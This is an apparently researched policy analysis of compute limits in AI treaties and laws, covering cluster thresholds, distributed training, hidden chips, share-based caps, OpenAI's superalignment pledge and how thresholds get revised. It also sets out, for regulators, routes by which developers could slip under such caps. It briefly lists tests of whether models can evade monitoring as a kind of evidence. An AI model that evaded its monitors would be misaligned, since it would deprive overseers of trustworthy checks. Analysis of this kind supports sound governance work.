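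A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them are open-weight, so the treaty is meant to stop only large modifications.

To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster would also need monitoring if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over any network.

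Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise, because a higher number would make secret training easier and a lower one would be harder to enforce. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so the rule would leave hobbyists alone. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. Even so, they say the limit may have to fall to eight.

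### How long would 16 chips take?

In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform 989 teraFLOP/s, half its 8-bit rate. Sixteen of them at 50% of peak speed deliver

$$16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 8 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The table shows how long one such site would take to reach each limit, and how long four would take working together without losses. The last row is a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for frontier models.

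| Training compute (FLOP) | One site | Four sites | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (approval needed) | 15 days | 4 days | Law only |
| 10^23 (limit for older models) | 5 months | 5 weeks | Law only |
| 10^24 (ban) | 4 years | 1 year | Time for one site, law for four |
| 10^26 | 400 years | 100 years | Time, unless hundreds of sites cooperate |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves all of these times. One site would then reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A developer can't lower its total by changing the number format, because the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

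The ban on new training is the only rule with much physical protection, and that protection works only against a single site. Anyone with 16 legal chips could train a model past the approval threshold in a few weeks without seeking approval. The same chips could exceed the limit on modifying older models in less than half a year, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit. The drafters accept the first gap because they think a model trained with 10^22 FLOP is probably harmless with current methods, and they set the threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. The second gap looks more serious because the model being modified may already be very capable.

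### Higher limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical limits: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column below is calculated from their figures, again at 50% of peak speed.

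| Proposal | Ban on training (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Largest unregulated cluster | Time for that cluster to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100s | 4 years |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | None given | None given | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 630 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 63 years |

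*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* exempt much larger clusters than the MIRI draft does, but their bans are physically harder to break using exempt clusters. *A Narrow Path* exempts clusters six times as large, but its ban starts at a thousand times as much compute, so a cheat would need hundreds of exempt clusters rather than a handful. However, these higher limits also allow models trained with up to 1,000 times as much compute. If the MIRI draft is right that much smaller models could become dangerous, making the bans harder to break helps little, because the limits are too high.

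*A Narrow Path* would also ban clusters faster than roughly 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those faster than roughly 100,000. The MIRI draft allows a declared data centre to be any size as long as inspectors can verify what it does.

### Training across distant sites

Four sites that train a model together count as one cluster of 64 H100s under the MIRI draft, so their owner would have to declare them. Whether the sites could train together secretly depends on how much data they must exchange. In ordinary training, chips share results after every step, so they need very fast links. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

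The draft's bandwidth limit would barely hinder such a method. If the model has 50 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one copy is 800 gigabits and takes 32 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second. Sites that exchange copies once an hour would spend about 1% of their time sending them. Even at 1 gigabit per second, each transfer would take 13 minutes.

Memory is a more useful constraint. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters unless it keeps moving data to and from slower memory. This makes it awkward, though not impossible, to train a very large model across sites that each stay under the limit.

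The largest successful decentralised training run so far was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). A run of that size would be well below a limit set near the frontier, but it could exceed a low one. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 50 times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval and half the level at which it bans training.

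A secret training run at the frontier would need far more organisation. To reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, a developer would have to link about 400 sites with 16 H100s each. The chips would cost roughly $200 million at 2025 prices. Somebody would probably notice the purchases, and some of the many people involved might talk. Under the draft, countries would make "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and whistleblowers would be protected and rewarded. Neither measure would help much against a smaller run on four sites in friends' offices.

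### Research on small clusters

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and much of the research behind them needs few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

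Barnett then tested two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a researcher may use in a period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the chips a researcher may own and use. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

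Important ideas can take little compute to develop. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under an hour and a half. Other innovations need many chips but hardly any total compute. For example, the tests of ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, used negligible FLOP on hardware as fast as 51 H100s. The 16-chip limit would have stopped the researchers from testing ZeRO at that scale outside a monitored facility, but a FLOP cap would not have affected them.

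A limit on chips can also allow more computation than a monthly FLOP cap. Sixteen H100s at half speed perform about 2 × 10^22 operations in 30 days, 20 times Barnett's example cap of 10^21. Like the US rule on rentals, the MIRI draft doesn't clearly stop a laboratory from running separate experiments at ten unlinked sites with 16 chips each.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that proves an idea at larger scale, so these innovations took more compute than the figures show. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to save compute, and they would probably find ways to experiment with less under a cap. The sample also covers only pre-training methods in two families of open models. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation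 in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a 16-chip limit would then be much more restrictive than the past data suggest.

Chip limits still leave much research possible, so the MIRI draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

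*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, instead has the US and China jointly control AI chips and raise the permitted level of capability step by step. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it also requires companies to publish their research. One critic replied that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about the algorithm even if it wasn't published, and either could run it in secret. Keeping it unpublished would still reduce the number of possible cheats, but it wouldn't stop cheating by the two governments that the treaty depends on most.

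### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips and initially leaves consumer hardware alone. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says that even the Chinese government couldn't use that many devices in secret.

The rules would tighten if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double. Governments would then issue a limited number of tradable production permits, make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or combine the two by requiring permits only for chips without the new design. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, though this could happen sooner if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Even after the number of devices in use had also doubled, a frontier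 training run would need 2.5–5% of them, which would be very hard to hide, so the plan's trigger leaves a wide margin.

The margin is much narrower for the MIRI draft, because its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of 5 × 10^26. If the plan's estimate scales down in proportion, a run of that size would take 0.01–0.02% of the world's devices. That is hundreds of thousands of machines if several billion are in use, about the size of a large network of hacked computers. The number is no longer absurd, although slow connections and small memories would make such a run very inefficient.

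Gaming cards are a more practical substitute than phones. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds that data centres could use them in place of specialised chips. Whether Chinese companies make a major effort to do this depends largely on how good China's own AI chips become, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services. A treaty that tracked specialised chips and closed those other routes would therefore make gaming cards more attractive. The MIRI draft partly covers this because it counts hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. It would require monitoring for a warehouse of gaming cards with the combined speed of more than 16 H100s, but not for a single card at home.

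None of these rules do much about people running small models that already exist. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also simulated disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and other harmful campaigns, and found that ten Nvidia V100s, an older chip that anyone can buy second-hand, would provide enough compute for any of them. The simulations assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these crimes, which Puri admits is not yet certain.

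A lower limit would not be a good answer to this, because a limit low enough to stop the criminals would also block ordinary commercial and academic work. Puri found that such work, including transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and training a recommendation system, needed more compute than the harmful campaigns.

### Finding hidden chips

A treaty also has to deal with large clusters that nobody declares. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what declared chips do, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing hidden chips. They think the first two remain manageable even with low limits. Inspectors can switch off a declared facility as a last resort, and only a handful of companies make the key parts of advanced AI chips. If factory tracking works, hidden chips are mainly a problem when the treaty begins, because their owners can't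 easily get more.

Hidden chips are much harder to find in smaller clusters. The table shows what would be visible from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long each cluster would need to break the MIRI draft's ban, again assuming it runs at 50% of peak speed.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this size | 2.3 days |
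| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months |

Satellite images work well only for the largest of these. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records, because many other businesses draw a steady load of 100 kilowatts. The figure of 10,000 depends on a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

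The MIRI draft therefore forbids clusters much smaller than those current methods can find from outside. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s is more than 60 times the permitted size and could complete a forbidden training run every few weeks. To find it, governments would need sales records, tips from employees and short-notice inspections.

Purchase records can show roughly how many chips are missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's more optimistic estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and other evidence. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together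 they could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days.

Plan A tolerates this because it is concerned with an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage, which are harder to achieve than one large training run. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips, or 300,000, would need more than a decade to achieve both. The MIRI draft aims to stop any run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the same 300,000 chips could exceed within two hours.

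Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can go missing even when governments are looking for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the low end of the range doesn't depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips, though, and could then declare them if it joined a treaty.

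Keeping track of chips is easier once inspectors know where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a simple method that countries could use immediately, in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could eventually report their own location. The MIRI drafters think it would take another two to five years to develop on-chip controls secure enough to resist governments, and more time to build or refit the chips.

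### Subtracting hidden compute from the cap

If a treaty limits the total compute a country may have, it could allow for hidden chips by lowering the limit on declared ones. With an overall limit *L* and an estimate *H* of hidden compute, the declared limit is

$$D = L - H$$

Suppose *L* is 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the treaty's technical body uses Epoch AI's smuggling estimates as a stand-in for hidden compute. The country's declared limit would be 1.21 million under the low estimate, 840,000 under the median, and zero under the high estimate, which is larger than *L* itself. The choice of estimate would matter more than most other terms of the treaty, and each country's rivals would have a reason to argue for a high one.

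The method gives countries a good reason to cooperate. Each chip that a country can show was scrapped, double-counted or already declared reduces *H* and lets the country run one more chip legally. A country might therefore open customs records or factory accounts that it would otherwise keep secret.

But the deduction punishes honest countries. A country that has hidden exactly 660,000 H100-equivalents still has its full 1.5 million after the deduction, while one that has hidden none has only 840,000. The deduction also increases the unmonitored share of a cheating country's compute. Inspectors could watch 69% of its compute if it declared 1.5 million chips on top of the hidden ones, but only 56% if it declared 840,000.

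A modest deduction for hidden chips, based on evidence about the particular country, seems more workable than one based on the worst case. This approach suits limits on total compute, since hidden and declared chips both count toward the total. But it doesn't help enforce a ban on large training runs, because a secret cluster could break the ban however few chips its owner has declared.

### Would low limits intrude on ordinary users?

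Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a global surveillance state. Alexander replies that only chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a person whose devices all cost less than that doesn't own one. He compares the rules to those for medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, and guesses that the AI chip industry, now about as regulated as the average US industry, would become one of the most regulated.

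This is a convincing answer to the claim that people would need a licence for a laptop. It is less complete for the MIRI draft, whose limit would affect some users who are neither hobbyists nor large companies. A university department with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to declare its 24 chips. The inconvenience might be small if the department could keep using the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Its researchers might object more strongly to the draft's restrictions on what they may study, which looser hardware rules would not remove.

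Searching for hidden chips could also intrude on people who have no AI chips. To find clusters of 100 H100s from electricity records, officials would have to examine customers who use about 100 kilowatts. That load would not stand out among the millions of mid-sized commercial buildings in the US. Officials could limit the intrusion by starting from chip sales and asking only about buyers whose chips have disappeared. That would work better for new chips, which factories can track, than for chips sold years ago.

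Pressure to monitor ordinary users would grow as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for dangerous training. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor them. They consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked, and would rather restrict a small number of researchers now.

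## How do room for growth and planned increases weaken a limit?

A limit can cover every relevant chip and still leave room for a developer's compute to grow. This headroom can arise in four ways: the limit starts above what developers use today, it is a share of a growing total, it refers to a total from some past date, or somebody can raise it later. Some headroom is sensible, because demand for AI is growing and nobody can pick a number that stays right for years. But at recent growth rates, a cap that looks strict can lose much of its effect in a year or two without anyone breaking it.

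Better algorithms loosen limits too. They don't change how much compute a developer may use, but they let the developer do more with it.

### Limits above present use

If a developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor *k* is

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Suppose a law capped Developer D at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice the 700,000 it controls. D would reach the cap in a year if its fleet doubled every year, or in six months if it quadrupled every year. Until then, the cap would do nothing.

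Quadrupling is plausible. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Limits on single training runs can also leave room for growth. *A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest run takes 10^26 FLOP would need about 20 months to reach the limit.

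A high limit is easier to adopt because it restricts nobody at first, and it can still stop a sudden jump in compute. But by the time it starts to restrict developers, they may have signed contracts for chips that it would forbid them to use, and they will have a strong reason to ask for a higher limit.

### A share of a growing fleet

In Larsen and Dean's example disclosures, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, a 3.3-fold cut. If the company's fleet doubles every year, research will again use as many chips as it did before the cut after about 1.7 years, even if the company keeps to 20%. Faster growth shortens that time, as the table shows for both the 20% example and the 15% cap.

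| Yearly growth in compute | Basis | Time to regain the original amount at 20% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Assumption | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5× | AI chips sold worldwide | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 3× | OpenAI's spending | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 4× | Anthropic's spending | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

These growth rates are only proxies for the growth of one company's fleet. The 2.5× figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, describes the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rather than the world's total stock. Spending also depends on chip and electricity prices.

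The cap still has an effect after 1.7 years. Without it, research compute would have grown along with the fleet, so the company always has 30% of the research compute it would otherwise have had. If the fleet doubles yearly, the company stays 1.7 years behind its uncapped path. A share cap therefore causes a single delay, after which research compute grows as fast as before. That may be enough if the aim is to gain time for a particular task, such as writing a law, but it won't hold research at a level that people have judged safe.

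ChinaTalk observes that each step up in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute, so American companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect. A share cap would therefore do less to bring about a long slowdown than its size suggests.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A percentage can also be based on a past total. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

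The words "to date" fixed the size of the pledge, however many chips OpenAI bought afterwards. If the company had secured 100,000 chips when it made the pledge, the pledge covered 20,000. If the total then tripled every year, it would reach a million in just over two years, and those 20,000 chips would be 2% of it. By July 2027 the share would be about 0.25%. Over the four years, the pledge would come to roughly 1% of the compute OpenAI used.

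OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even this. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20% of the 2023 total. One of these people said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 compute in every year, or a twentieth in each of four years.

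Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public account is consistent with theirs. When he resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

The pledge failed mainly because OpenAI had published neither the compute total behind the "20%" nor a timetable, so outsiders couldn't work out how many chips it owed by what date. Growth mattered less, because only ten months had passed and OpenAI fell short even when measured against the old, smaller total. But the baseline would have made the pledge small even if OpenAI had kept it in full.

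More recently, developers have tended to report how they use compute without promising a share. For example, Anthropic published a 6% figure for safety work in September 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed went to safety projects. Anthropic presents these figures as measurements and sets no minimum, though it expects them to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

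The company has made a commitment about staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees. A fixed number of staff becomes a smaller share as the workforce grows, much as OpenAI's 20% would have become a smaller share of its compute as that grew.

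As a fleet grows, using a dated baseline instead of the current fleet makes a minimum weaker and a maximum stricter. The table shows this for D, assuming its fleet doubles every year and it has a 15% maximum for capabilities research and a 20% minimum for safety research.

| H100-equivalents | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's fleet | 700,000 | 1,400,000 | 2,800,000 | 5,600,000 |
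| Research maximum, 15% of current fleet | 105,000 | 210,000 | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| Research maximum, 15% of starting fleet | 105,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Safety minimum, 20% of current fleet | 140,000 | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Safety minimum, 20% of starting fleet | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

A company that wanted an easy commitment would cap capabilities research at 15% of its fleet at the time and promise 20% of its starting fleet to safety. After three years, it could use 840,000 chips for capabilities and 140,000 for safety, and both percentages would still look reasonable to the public. A strict commitment would base the research cap on the starting fleet and the safety share on the fleet at the time.

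### How better algorithms loosen a FLOP limit

A fixed limit on training compute doesn't grow with the fleet, but the models that developers can train within it become more capable every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability as it did a year earlier. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 3.5-fold. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match a later run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty bans training.

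| Time since the limit took effect | At 3.5× a year (FLOP) | At 6× a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the MIRI draft treaty would allow. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a legal run would match it after about seven months. To keep legal models from becoming more capable, the treaty would have to cut its limit 36-fold in two years, to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would monitor, could perform that many operations in about six weeks. The treaty could therefore lower its limit as algorithms improved, but it would soon ban runs that inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

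These calculations assume that algorithms improve as fast under a cap as without one. They may improve more slowly, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments, which use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how the length of tasks that AI can complete depends on compute and algorithms, and assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

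In *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a model on the forum LessWrong, software efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, but more slowly as the easy improvements run out. The model leaves out some costs of starting again from scratch, so a real tenfold cut in compute would probably slow progress somewhat more than it estimates.

The effect may be smaller. As described earlier, Barnett found that about half of a sample of important innovations would have been possible under quite strict caps. *cruxes for overhang 1* argues that developers with rapidly growing compute don't look for the harder efficiency gains, and that restricting compute could make them start. If some of the methods they found also worked at large scale, models could become more capable than before once the restriction ended.

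Suppose a cap halves the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what took 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, instead of 3.6 × 10^25. The limit would still be six times looser than its drafters intended.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relaying McCandlish's posts, reports that the count includes reinforcement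 learning and other later training.

A reply to backslashN points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic still has duties as a frontier developer under California's SB 53. But most of its 2026 models would not count as frontier models, so the law wouldn't require a separate transparency report for each of them. Developers learned to build stronger models without crossing California's threshold, which the state didn't raise.

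The disclosure also weakens the case for treaties that rely on finding large clusters. A determined government might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in under eight months. backslashN draws a similar conclusion about Plan A, which assumes that only monitored clusters are big enough to make dangerous use of published algorithms. But a thief or rival would need Anthropic's methods as well as the chips, and Anthropic keeps most of its methods secret.

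McCandlish recommends a lower threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has suggested 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's research service in 2025, recommended the opposite change, raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The recommendations differ partly because they serve different purposes. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it has to rise as developers train with more compute. McCandlish worries about capable models that escape regulation, and a threshold meant to catch every model above a given level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve.

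One number can't serve both purposes for long, so anyone who proposes updating a compute threshold should say which purpose it is meant to serve. Otherwise, the same evidence of faster progress could justify either raising or lowering it.

### Who can change a limit?

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold in light of technological developments. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. No formula determines the new number, so the Commission can respond to surprises such as Anthropic's disclosure, but developers can also lobby for a higher figure whenever their models approach the current one. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews with help from expert groups.

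Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Requiring legislation makes updates slower, but it also protects the threshold from being quietly raised or lowered.

US officials could adjust the minimum shares that AI Futures Project proposed based on a single score for frontier models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They could keep some of the tests private so that companies can't train for them. Outside evaluators would test models that companies use only internally. If capabilities rose faster than planned, the government might, for example, raise the minimum for customers from 70% to 80%. This deals with better algorithms directly, because the government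 responds to what models can do rather than to the number of operations that went into them.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could change over time, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The Infobae opinion piece *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) objects that the proposal has no number, deadline or arbiter, and no role for the government. Without an arbiter, a company could decide for itself that its safeguards were adequate, and the limit would rise whenever the company was ready to exceed it.

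OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the thresholds by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the data but thinks loss is inadequate as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

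OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures comparing each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have left room for the entire gain from GPT-4o to o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz also reads the data as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. He still considers loss a useful measure alongside others.

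Kaplan would combine several kinds of evidence, including capability benchmarks after full training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors based inside the companies. This is harder to turn into a rule than a single number, because two honest regulators could look at the same mixed results and disagree about whether to allow the next step.

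Whoever decides will also need evidence developers haven't filtered. The evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A regulator who had used the public report to set next year's limit would have set it too high.

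A developer usually makes decisions about a voluntary limit alone. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January and intends to wait longer if its security work isn't far enough along. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can judge when the work is finished. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October about a delay of more than a month. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the disclosure makes the delay more credible, but it gives outsiders no say in when the delay ends.

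### Reasons to leave room

Customer demand is the most obvious reason to leave room for growth, but it justifies room only in total compute, not in research compute. A cap at today's total would soon force a growing company to turn away customers, including hospitals and schools that have nothing to do with frontier research. D could serve ten times as many customers with a fleet ten times as large while keeping its research at 105,000 chips.

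A stronger argument is that a fixed FLOP limit could rule out safer algorithms that need more compute. AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, so they would need ten times the compute to reach the same capability. A regulator could allow the extra compute only for an approved safer method, but it would then have to make sure that the developer didn't use that compute to run the more efficient algorithm instead.

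A threshold that nobody can raise may also end up covering the wrong companies. If ordinary commercial AI models eventually take 10^25 FLOP to train, regulators will spend their time on hundreds of models that pose little risk. This is a good reason to review thresholds for reporting and testing, where covering too many models mostly adds paperwork and takes up attention. It is a weaker reason to raise the threshold for a ban, because a small company that never approached the frontier could ask for an exception.

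Some room for growth may be politically necessary to get any limit at all. OpenAI's four large compute contracts come to about $710 billion over several years, 14 times what it earns in a year at its current rate, by Infobae's calculation. A company with such contracts will fight a cap at its present size much harder than one that rises in steps. OpenAI's leaders also admit that pausing training in September hurt their competitive position, and they want common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. If headroom is necessary, the parties should at least write down how much they have agreed to, in chips or FLOP per year, so that everyone can see what the limit will allow three years later.

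### Keeping increases under control

An absolute ceiling is the simplest safeguard for a share cap. For example, D's research could be limited to 15% of its fleet or 150,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is less. If the fleet doubled every year, D would reach the ceiling after about six months and stay there. A plain 15% cap would allow 840,000 chips after three years. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* would add a progressive tax below its hard cap, so a company pays more as it approaches the cap. Unlike a ceiling alone, the tax gives companies a reason to use less than they are allowed.

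The ceiling could also rise at a fixed rate. In May 2023, Altman and Brockman suggested an agreed annual limit on the growth of the most powerful AI. If D's 105,000 chips could grow by 50% a year, D would have about 354,000 after three years. Everyone would know each increase in advance, and nobody would have to negotiate it. But the ceiling would keep rising even if new dangers appeared, unless regulators could stop it.

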